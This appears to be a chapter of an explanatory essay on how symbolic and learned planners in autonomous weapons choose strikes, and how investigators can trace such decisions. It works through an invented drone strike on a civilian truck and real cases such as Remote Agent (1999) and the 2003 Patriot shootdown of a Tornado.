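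With the truck inside the area and no person detected, the planner can use the strike action immediately. The plan [strike] reaches the goal at a cost of 1 and [look again, strike] at a cost of 2, so the planner chooses the first. Withdrawing does not destroy the target, so it appears in neither plan. The aircraft would withdraw only if the search found no plan and another part of the software set withdrawal as the fallback.

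A planner of this type won't look again, because the written problem treats the label as true and a second look only adds to the plan's cost. A person would look again because the label might be wrong. Raising the cost of a strike doesn't change the planner's choice. If a strike cost 10, striking immediately would cost 10 and looking again first would cost 11, so the planner would still strike immediately.

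Suppose the engineers now add "seen twice" to the preconditions for a strike. That fact is missing at the start, so the plan cannot begin with a strike. Looking again adds the fact and makes a strike possible. The lowest-cost plan is now [look again, strike], with a cost of 2.

This rule can still be useless if the engineers write it badly. "Seen twice" records only that the aircraft has observed the vehicle twice, whatever the images show. Unless the software also recalculates "radar vehicle" from the new image, the aircraft will circle the truck, take a picture that might have shown it wasn't a radar vehicle, and strike anyway.

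The condition about people has a similar weakness. Because the planner counts missing facts as false, it treats a broken camera the same as a search that found nobody. A safer description would require a positive fact, such as "search for people completed", that the software adds only when the camera is working and has a clear view. Even this would not reveal a man under a roof, and the truck's driver was in his cab, where the roof may have hidden him.

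### When the facts change or remain uncertain

These methods belong to classical planning, which *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes as planning with deterministic actions in a fully observable environment. Neither assumption holds for an aircraft looking for vehicles. Engineers usually handle this by replanning. After each action, the software compares the facts it expected with those it observes, and if they differ, it searches again from the new state.

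If the second view of the truck scored 0.62, software with a well-written two-look rule would remove "radar vehicle", the planner would find no way to reach its goal, and the aircraft would withdraw. But replanning only helps with changes that the sensors detect before the strike. If the software checks the preconditions only when it makes the plan, a person who walks up to the truck ten seconds later will not change the plan, so the software has to check them again just before release.

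Other planners keep track of the uncertainty and compare the average outcomes of actions. Suppose designers assign 10 points to destroying a radar vehicle, −100 to hitting a civilian truck and −1 to a second look, and tests have shown that a score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance of a radar vehicle. Striking at once would then average 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0.1 points. If a second look always identified the vehicle correctly, and the aircraft then struck only radar vehicles, looking again would average 0.91 × 10 − 1 = 8.1 points, so the planner would look again even without a rule requiring it.

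It would strike at once if the designers had set the penalty for hitting a civilian truck at 5 points, because striking would then be worth 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 5 = 8.65. An investigator can read both penalties in the file, and whoever chose 5 would have to justify it. These planners also need much more computation, because they must consider every possible result of a look.

### Task networks, behaviour trees and fixed rules

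A hierarchical task network planner starts with a task and breaks it into smaller tasks, using methods that people have written. The task "engage vehicle" might break down into "confirm identity", "check for people" and "strike". There might be two methods for confirming identity, such as circling the aircraft for another view or sending an image to an operator. The planner keeps choosing methods until the plan contains only actions that the machine can carry out directly.

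If every method for engaging a vehicle includes confirmation, the planner cannot return a plan that contains only [strike], however well that plan would score. Written methods make surprising plans less likely, but the planner can fail when no method fits the situation, even if some sequence of actions would have worked. The planner also still has to search among the methods. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), no heuristic, old or new, solved the nine largest instances of a robot problem within the limit.

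Behaviour trees, which spread to robotics from video games, involve no search. The software runs through a tree of checks and actions many times a second, and each node returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure, while a fallback node stops at the first success. The aircraft's tree could have a fallback node at the top with three branches, in this order: a sequence that checks the conditions for a strike and then strikes, an action to look again, and an action to withdraw. The truck passes all the checks, so the aircraft strikes. The software tries the strike branch first because an engineer put it first, and it never compares striking with looking again.

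A machine with a fixed if-then rule is simpler still. It strikes if the score is at least 0.85, the object is in the area and no person is detected. Like the landmine that SIPRI describes, it evaluates no alternatives.

Forward search, the behaviour tree and the fixed rule would all have struck the truck under the original conditions, and video of the three strikes would look the same. An official who said that the aircraft had weighed its options would be right only about the version that searches. To change the behaviour, engineers would have to edit a precondition or a cost in the search version, or reorder the branches or edit the conditions in the tree.

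### What symbolic planning costs

A person has to write the model, which *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes as labour-intensive work with results that are brittle when the environment varies. A model written for one planner may also not work with another. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) reports that an existing domain file had to be modified to run two widely used planners on household robot tasks, because it had been designed for only one of them. The paper suggests that the file was probably written just to generate data, with little effort to suit other planners. A military contractor that reuses an old domain file could run into the same problem, and a small change made for compatibility might alter what the planner is allowed to do.

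Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write some of a planner's input files. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote from ordinary language worked almost every time on most classical problems. How closely the files matched the benchmark's own problems varied more, so a file that works can still describe the wrong problem.

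Facts that nobody thought to include are harder to fix than incorrect ones. If the domain file has no term for a telephone mast, the planner cannot take one into account, even if a camera operator could see it plainly. Engineers also have a reason to leave facts out, because each true-or-false fact doubles the number of states the planner may have to search. Thirty such facts allow 2³⁰ states, about 1.07 billion. If ten actions are usable at every step, there are a trillion possible sequences of twelve actions. No known method solves all planning problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

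Good heuristics make many large problems manageable. Gestrin and Seipp ran greedy search on 720 competition tasks, allowing 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. With a heuristic that gives almost no guidance, the planner solved 116 tasks and ran out of memory on 550. It solved 352 with the best heuristic designed by people. The truck decision involves so few facts that a planner can make it almost instantly, but a planner that coordinates twenty aircraft with limited fuel would need a good heuristic.

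### Classical planners and language models on the same tasks

A language model can also act as the planner, reading the PDDL files and writing a plan without running a search program. Early models were very bad at this. The best direct comparison with classical planners is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who later added newer models. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages, and checked every plan with a separate validation program. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and the language models had one attempt. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names in the files with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

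| System | Type | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
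| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is small and depends on the mix of domains. The model solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, against 31. Its reasoning also showed that it recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training. Yet in the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names. A result for one model is evidently a poor guide to another, since *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that the success rate of direct planning by language models fell to 0 per cent on block-stacking tasks with changed names.

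The comparison also omits several things that matter in a weapon. Corrêa and colleagues discarded invalid plans, whereas a machine without a validation program would try to carry them out. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. Every system also received correct facts. If a file wrongly lists "radar vehicle" as true, a better planner won't correct the error and will be more likely to find a plan for the strike.

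Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be optimal. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, seem to disagree. They gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking puzzles, some with more than 100 blocks to retrieve, and report that it tracked the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". A* with an admissible heuristic solved none of the puzzles. But A* had only 60 seconds for each, and the puzzles had a simple enough structure for the researchers to calculate the optimal cost with a short formula. The detailed results are also less impressive than the summary. In the series with growing numbers of blocks to retrieve, the model solved about 58 per cent of the puzzles, and only 21 per cent optimally. When two of those blocks shared each tower, the optimal share fell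 to 10 per cent. The model also doesn't guarantee that its plans are optimal, as A* does when it finishes.

A planner must sometimes show that no plan exists, for instance when the aircraft ought to withdraw. A classical planner can do this by trying every reachable state, if it has enough time and memory. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability in language models with 1,040 questions. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action was usable and what it would change, but hardly better at judging which states or goals were reachable. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

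Researchers can also have a language model write part of a symbolic planner and leave the search to ordinary software. Corrêa and colleagues found that heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 raised the number of tasks a simple planner solved from 243 to 373 out of 720. Gestrin and Seipp obtained a heuristic that works across domains. It solved 368 tasks, 16 more than the best heuristic designed by people. A strange heuristic may lead a greedy planner to a wasteful plan, but it cannot make the planner use a strike whose preconditions are false, because the search program checks them separately.

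In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs to solve every task in a domain, along with mathematical proofs that they do. It failed to produce a proof for the package-delivery domain, although its program may still be correct.

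## Tracing a symbolic planner's decision

An investigator who wants to know why a symbolic planner chose a strike can retrace the decision in four steps. She recovers the facts stored in the planner at the time, runs the same version of the planner on them, checks that every precondition held, and asks why the planner did not choose an alternative. In the invented case, the planner used so few facts that she could do most of this by hand. Real systems need software for each step, and researchers have built some of it.

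### Recovering the facts and rerunning the planner

The investigator needs the facts that were in the planner's list when it selected the strike, including the false ones. In the invented case, the list contains "radar vehicle" and "inside area" but nothing about a person. If she first corrects the list because she knows the object was a telephone truck, the planner will not select a strike and she won't learn why it did. She should also find out where each fact came from. The classifier supplied "radar vehicle", the aircraft's navigation system might have supplied "inside area", and an operator might have typed in others.

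She then needs the same domain file, task file, planner version and settings. A planner that returns the best plan it has found after two seconds may return a different one on a faster computer. If two plans score the same, the choice between them may depend on a detail as trivial as the order in which an engineer listed the actions.

When a rerun doesn't match the original, the most likely reason is a different input. NASA engineers saw this in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for an experiment. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), they had tested the planner on the ground the day before, under conditions they believed were practically identical. In flight, it had to abandon many more partial plans before it found a complete one. The engineers noticed because one of their tools plotted the progress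 of the search. They traced the difference to a file of asteroids for the navigation camera, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

### Checking the preconditions

The program VAL can check a plan against the planner's files. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL starts from the initial facts and takes the actions in order, testing each action's preconditions before applying its effects. At the end, it tests whether the goal holds.

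If an action's precondition isn't met, VAL can report which part failed. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has a complicated precondition and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. They also used VAL to plan operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, where it checked that the battery stayed above a minimum charge throughout an activity, not just at the beginning and end. A weapon may need a similar check, since "no person detected" can be true when the aircraft releases a bomb but become false before the bomb lands.

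For the invented aircraft, VAL would accept the plan [strike], and an official could truthfully say that the aircraft had followed its rules. The error was the false fact "radar vehicle", which entered before planning began. If VAL rejected the plan, the investigator would have to look for a gap in the records or a fault in the software that checks preconditions.

VAL does not explain why the planner chose this plan over another valid one. It also uses the planner's own description of the world, so it cannot detect errors in that description.

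### Why the aircraft did not look again

Fox, Long and Magazzeni point out in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that when someone asks a planner why it chose an action, "Because it got me closer to the goal" is not a useful answer. They think the person usually has an alternative in mind and wants to know what was wrong with it. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is called contrastive. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) supports their view with a user study in which the vast majority of questions about plans were contrastive. The study covered only three small planning problems, so it is limited evidence of what people would ask after an attack. But a lawyer checking whether the people who planned an attack took feasible precautions has to ask contrastive questions.

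To answer it, Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the disputed point, forcing the alternative action, and letting the planner continue. The planner may undo the forced action. For example, if the investigator makes the aircraft turn left, it may turn back and resume its old route. She can forbid the planner to return to the earlier state, but the new plan may still rejoin the original a few steps later. She can then compare the costs of the two plans between the points where they split and rejoin. In the 2021 paper, the question becomes a constraint, such as "the plan must contain a second look", and the planner runs again on the restricted problem.

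For the invented aircraft, with withdrawal as the fallback, the reruns would give these results:

| Change before the rerun | Plan returned | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | [strike] | 1 |
| Require a second look first | [look again, strike] | 2 |
| Delete the fact "radar vehicle" | None, so the aircraft withdraws | – |
| Add the fact "person detected" | None, so the aircraft withdraws | – |

The planner left out the second look because of a single unit of cost, and an engineer may have given every action a cost of 1 without much thought. The reruns also show that the aircraft would not have struck without the false fact, so the investigator has to examine the classifier as well as the costs.

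The planner's files don't show what a second look would have revealed, because the only effect they list for it is adding the fact "seen twice". To find out, the investigator would have to run the classifier on images of similar trucks from other angles.

Fox and colleagues also warn that the person asking may judge plans by a different measure from the planner's. A lawyer may ask why the aircraft did not choose the safest plan. If the file contains only the costs in the table, the answer is that the planner never compared the plans for safety.

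An official might claim that the aircraft had no alternative, perhaps because it lacked the fuel for a second look. If the planner finds no plan that includes a second look, the investigator has to check whether it tried every possibility or ran out of time. Fox and colleagues say planners are typically not very good at proving that no plan exists. They suggest using model checkers, programs that examine every state a system can reach. But they say it is extremely hard to turn such a search into a short argument a person can follow.

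### Comparing the planner's model with a person's

People can also find a plan strange because they have a different picture of the task from the planner's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of changes to the person's picture. Let M be the person's model of the task, π the machine's plan and C(π, M) the cost of that plan in that model. An explanation E is a set of changes for which

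C(π, M + E) ≤ C(π′, M + E) for every other plan π′,

so that the machine's plan is the best one, or joint best, in the updated model. The smallest set of changes that achieves this leaves out every difference that has nothing to do with the plan.

Suppose the commander of the invented aircraft knows, after the attack, that the object was a telephone truck. He also believes that the planner had to look twice before any strike, and he is wrong about how much fuel the aircraft had. To make [strike] the best plan in his model, the explanation has to add the fact "radar vehicle" and remove the precondition "seen twice". It doesn't have to correct his belief about the fuel. The two changes matter for different legal reasons. The added fact leads the lawyer to the classifier, which labelled the truck a radar vehicle. Because removing the precondition shows that the commander had misunderstood his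 own weapon, the lawyer will also want to know whether anyone had told him how it worked.

The method treats the machine's model as the one to adopt. In the invented case, the commander is right about the truck and the planner is wrong, so an explanation that persuades him the truck was a radar vehicle would mislead him. An investigator can still use the list of differences, but she has to check each one against the wreckage, the images and witness accounts before deciding whose model to correct.

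In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people, using a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made one of two maps out of date. In the first study, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans to a teammate with the outdated map. The 12 participants not told to be brief mostly listed every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 who had to use as little information as possible gave the kind of minimal explanation the theory recommends.

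In the second study, 27 participants saw 12 maps each and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly" able to judge correctly, and a majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. But the robot's map was always the accurate one, and all of its routes could be carried out. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would notice if a robot's explanation relied on something false, and greater trust is a bad result if they wouldn't.

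Some participants in the first study gave shorter explanations for plans that the robot had already carried out. If a robot has driven through a corridor, its teammate can infer that no rubble blocked the way. Leaving out such facts is dangerous after an attack. An analyst who sees the aircraft strike may infer that the object was a radar vehicle, but the strike shows only that the planner had listed it as one.

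A decision may have more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently. Suppose a strike required either "radar vehicle" or "confirmed by operator", and both were on the planner's list. Either fact alone would explain the strike, so an official could mention the operator's confirmation and leave out the classifier. An investigator should ask for all the smallest explanations.

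The original method also assumes that the machine has an accurate model of what the person believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later work that fits one explanation to several possible models of the person, which would suit a courtroom better, since a judge, a general and a victim's family start from different beliefs. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used language models to let people ask about plans in conversation, and compared this with an interface that fills in fixed templates. A conversational system could help a lawyer who cannot read planning files, but she would still need an engineer to check its answers against the reruns, because a language model can produce a fluent answer that the planner's results do not support.

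### Remote Agent, 1999

All these methods examine the plan and the files behind it, but the fault can be in the software that carries out the plan. Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned general goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids, into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks into commands and issued them. A third program compared the commands with sensor readings to work out the spacecraft's state.

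The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engineers saw that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as expected. The spacecraft was healthy, and the software was working apart from the blocked plan. Bernard and colleagues sent commands directly to the executive to get more information, which would be impossible with a munition that had destroyed itself on impact. They then stopped the experiment, and by late afternoon they had found the cause.

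The cause was a timing fault in the executive, which Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One task in the software checked a counter to see whether a new event had occurred. If not, it went to sleep until the next event. In flight, an event arrived between the check and the sleep. The task did not detect it and went to sleep, while another task was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send. Neither could continue, a condition called a deadlock. The programmers should have made the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

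An investigator who reran only the planner would have found nothing wrong. Rerunning the whole system would probably not have helped either, because the deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

Havelund's group at NASA had found the same pattern in another part of the executive in 1997. They had used a model checker to try the possible orders in which tasks could run in a simplified version of the code. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight. In 1999, the group tried to find the new fault without being told where it was. They received the source code on a Friday. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines by reading, others built a simplified model of them, and on Sunday the model checker reported the deadlock. They knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and several of them recognised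 the pattern from 1997. Investigators without that experience might need much longer than a weekend.

The engineers had also written a correction but had not tested it enough, so the project decided not to send it to the spacecraft. Remote Agent ran again on Friday for six hours and completed the remaining objectives. During this run, a sensor message to Remote Agent was lost, which left the software with the wrong state for the ion engine. The error was harmless, but when the engineers wrote their report, they had not found out why the message disappeared. This error resembles the truck strike more closely than the deadlock does, because the software was reasoning from false information.

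One of their tools for watching the spacecraft displayed the progress of the plan but could not handle missing data packets, and Bernard and colleagues say it produced some wrong conclusions about which tasks were under way. An investigator who reconstructs an attack from an incomplete log could make the same mistake.

### The Patriot battery, 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. This account mostly follows the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

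Patriot's rule-based software compared an object's flight with written criteria and displayed a symbol, and the human crew launched the missile. The software was not a planner in the full sense, because it did not search through sequences of actions to reach a goal. The case is still useful because the inquiry had to trace a lethal decision through readable rules, sensor data and human procedure.

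The criteria covered the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the system analysed factors including speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. Engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

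In the invented case, a false fact satisfies a rule. The Tornado, however, was descending towards the battery, as far as the summary indicates, and there is no firm evidence that it replied to any identification signal during its mission. The rule produced a false conclusion from accurate observations, an error that an investigator would have missed by checking only whether the sensors had worked.

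The identification system, which could use several types of signal, had failed on both sides. The battery could send an encrypted signal called Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power. Some failures like this did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew probably did not know. There was a procedure for aircraft that could not identify themselves, but a crew had to know about the fault to use it. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. It isn't clear how much those codes would have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole identification system.

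The classification software treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also sent no reply. The invented planner has a similar weakness, because it treats a broken camera as proof that nobody is nearby.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. According to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This answers a contrastive question about the crew, the same type a lawyer would ask about the aircraft's second look.

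Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the machine chose the target.

The board's eight contributory factors also included the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and misleading instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but the board criticised those rules as not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. As with the telephone truck, if the people and software followed the rules, the inquiry then turns to whoever wrote them.

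### The limits of readable rules

The board could criticise Patriot's criteria because it learned what they were based on. A reader may find a threshold in a file but not the reason somebody chose it. The number 0.85 in the invented aircraft might come from a careful trial, or an engineer might have copied it from an older product. Only test reports, messages or the engineer's memory could show which. Secrecy can also hide the values themselves. The published summary calls the Patriot criteria "very broad" but gives no values, so outsiders cannot work out whether narrower ones would have excluded the Tornado.

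Large numbers of rules are hard to understand because of how they combine. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs that might affect each other, not counting groups of three or more. Suppose one rule marks any vehicle close to a known air-defence site as military. A second marks any military vehicle with a mast as a radar, and a third drops the requirement for a second look near air defences, because the enemy may shoot the aircraft down. Each rule is defensible alone, but together they would lead the system to classify a passing telephone truck with a mast as a radar and attack it without a second look.

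After such a strike, an investigator with good logs can follow the three rules that applied and ignore the other 997. Finding the combination beforehand is much harder, because nobody knows which three to look at. This weakens the claim that readable rules would have let a commander foresee the strike.

Developers may also struggle to keep a written model accurate. Remote Agent's team filed 580 problem reports over two years. Of these, 233 concerned the planner, and about 45 per cent of those were about its model of the spacecraft. Testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes, but some turns could take more than an hour. Recognising that error required knowledge of the spacecraft, even though anyone could have read the assumption.

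Imprecise timestamps can make a planner appear to have broken a rule it followed. Suppose the invented aircraft's camera software had added "person detected" a twentieth of a second after the final check before a strike. If the log recorded only whole seconds, the two events would appear simultaneous. The investigator might include the detection in the rerun, find that the planner produced no plan, and wrongly conclude that it had violated its rule during the attack.

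A rule can also be clear and correctly applied but incomplete. In the invented domain file, the only listed effect of a strike is "target destroyed". The file omits the effects on the driver, on people in nearby houses and on the hospital that depends on a cable under the road. VAL would not reveal these omissions, and neither would a rerun with an alternative action, because both use the same file. Someone who knows what the weapon does to its surroundings has to read the file to find what is missing.

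## How a learned planner chooses an action

An investigator studying a learned planner has to look at how people trained it, whether with a reward or with recordings of experts, and at what it does when it chooses an action. It has no domain file to check for missing facts or badly chosen costs. Some learned planners work through possible futures before each action, while others respond directly, as training has shaped them to.

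### Learning the value of an action

In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, the planner learns a value for each action in each situation. Researchers write this value as Q(*s*, *a*), and correct values satisfy the equation

Q(*s*, *a*) = r + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *r* is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The term max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action available in *s*′. The discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an action can lead to several situations, the right-hand side is an average over them.

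Suppose the designers of the invented aircraft set a reward of 1 for striking a radar vehicle, a penalty of c for striking anything else, and 0 for withdrawing. A second look carries a penalty of 0.05 and always identifies the object. The discount factor is 0.95, and a score of 0.91 again means a 91 per cent chance that the object is a radar vehicle.

Training starts from guesses and corrects them. Say the planner first values looking again at 0.50. In one simulated flight it looks again and finds a radar vehicle, which it can strike for a reward of 1. The equation gives −0.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.90, so the training program raises the estimate a little, perhaps to 0.54. In another flight the object is a civilian truck, the best remaining action is to withdraw, and the equation gives −0.05, so the estimate falls. Over many flights it settles near

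0.91 × 0.90 + 0.09 × (−0.05) = 0.8145,

which is the same as −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.91. The value of striking at once settles near 0.91 − 0.09c. The planner's choice then depends on numbers that people picked before training:

| Settings | Strike now | Look again | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, γ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.8145 | Strike |
| c = 2, γ = 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.8145 | Look again |
| c = 1, γ = 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.8236 | Look again |

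With the discount factor γ at 0.95, the choice flips when the penalty c is about 1.06. A lawyer would probably ask who chose the penalty but might not think to ask about γ, which engineers often set to make training work. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.96 would have made the aircraft go round for another look.

The margin in the first row is only 0.0055. These values are usually stored in a neural network, which approximates them, and an error of 0.01 in either estimate could reverse the choice. The investigator can check the estimates here because the case has three actions and one uncertain fact, but nobody knows the correct values for a real aircraft in a real landscape.

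These settings also create an unwritten threshold for striking. When c is 1, striking is worth more than looking again only if the chance of a radar vehicle is above 0.95 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.905. The commander has approved a threshold of 0.85, but a well-trained planner would look again if the chance were between 0.85 and 0.905. The truck's 0.91 was just high enough for an immediate strike.

In flight, the planner feeds the situation into the network, gets three numbers back and takes the action with the highest, without doing any of this arithmetic. It compares estimates of the future made during training, but does not work out what would follow from this particular strike. Editing the penalty in a symbolic planner's file can change its next decision, but raising c after training has no effect on a Q-learning planner until somebody retrains it. If a legal adviser had asked for a higher penalty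 the week before the flight, the investigator would need to know whether anyone retrained the network or only changed the number.

Many systems train two networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that learns to choose actions with high estimated values. The aircraft needs only the actor in flight, and the actor chooses an action without comparing values.

### The rewards behind a dogfighting program

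*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that flew a simulated F-16 in a 2020 competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team that built it came mostly from Lockheed Martin, a military contractor. The program came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

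The competition's simulator gave a reward only for damage. An aircraft inflicted damage by pointing its nose almost exactly at an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An untrained program might never manage this, and so never learn. The team therefore added smaller rewards for pointing towards the opponent and closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three policies with different rewards, then a fourth network to select among them ten times a second. The chosen policy moved the controls 50 times a second.

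Two of the three policies differed mainly in their reward for aiming. For the "conservative shooter", the team multiplied this reward by 3 at every distance. For the "aggressive shooter", the multiplier rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet. The aggressive policy learned to take the most damaging shots, even when they left it open to a counter-attack.

The team reached these formulas by having experts, including a former pilot, watch recordings of simulated fights, and then adjusting the rewards until the behaviour looked right. So an investigator who finds a penalty of 1 for hitting a civilian truck should be slow to conclude that the designers valued a civilian life the same as one radar. They may have started with a penalty of 10 and lowered it because the aircraft circled until its fuel ran out. That history might be more damaging than the number, and it would be in old versions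 of the training files.

Pope and colleagues used a method that also rewards a policy for varying its choices, which helps it explore during training. The method pushes each action's probability towards being proportional to e^(Q/α), where α controls how much the choices vary. With α at 0.1 and the values in the first row of the table, the invented planner would strike in about 51 per cent of identical situations and look again in about 49 per cent. If the engineers left this randomness on in flight, the planner chose to strike the truck at random, with nearly even odds of looking again instead.

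A rerun may give a different result even without deliberate randomness. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different types of graphics processor. They suspected rounding but had not confirmed it. The differences built up over thousands of control movements and sometimes turned a win into a loss, so the team cut off the later decimal places during training. In the invented example, a difference of a millionth is far too small to reverse even the 0.0055 margin directly, but accumulated differences could bring the aircraft to the truck at a slightly different angle and change the score. Anyone who wants to repeat the flight should use the same type of processor.

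### Copying experts

Imitation learning replaces the reward with examples. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) distinguishes two main types. In behavioural cloning, the planner learns to do what an expert did in the same situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, software looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

A cloned planner learns to copy recorded actions. Suppose the developers of the invented aircraft recorded instructors in 100 simulated encounters with objects that scored around 0.9, and the instructors struck at once in 70 of them. Training would push the planner towards striking. Some instructors may have struck only because they were short of fuel or had seen something on a screen that the planner does not receive, but the recordings do not include their reasons. A small early mistake can also take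 the aircraft into a situation that no instructor faced, where the planner has no example to copy.

Search, an Air Force test pilot, thinks that training a planner to replicate human behaviour can make it easier to interpret. This is plausible to a point, since an investigator can interview the instructors whose behaviour was recorded. But the instructors can explain only their own choices, and the network may have learned a different pattern that also fits the recordings.

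Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem, because several rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every instructor looked twice before firing, the software cannot determine whether they wanted to spare civilians or to save ammunition. The two rewards would lead to different choices when ammunition was plentiful.

### Searching with a learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that compares possible futures when it chooses an action. MuZero searches ahead without knowing the rules of the game, using three learned parts. The first turns recent observations, such as images of a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.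 The third estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests promising actions.

Before each move, MuZero uses these parts to simulate sequences of actions, exploring the more promising ones further. It ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then picks a move at random, with odds that depend on how often the search tried each one. If the invented aircraft had a planner like this and kept a log, the investigator could see how many times the search had tried the action of looking again, whether five or 300, and what value it had found.

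She would still struggle to tell which situations the search had simulated. Unlike a symbolic planner's list of facts, a hidden state in MuZero doesn't have to mean anything in particular, as long as it helps predict rewards, values and good actions. One of the hidden states might represent the truck turning out to be civilian, but it wouldn't be labeled that way.

The search may also matter less than it seems. In Atari games, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means following its trained policy, and using more than about 100 simulations brought no further improvement. Search made a much larger difference in Go. So a manufacturer could truthfully say that its planner searches ahead, even if the planner would make most of the same choices without searching. An engineer could test this by turning the search off and comparing the choices.

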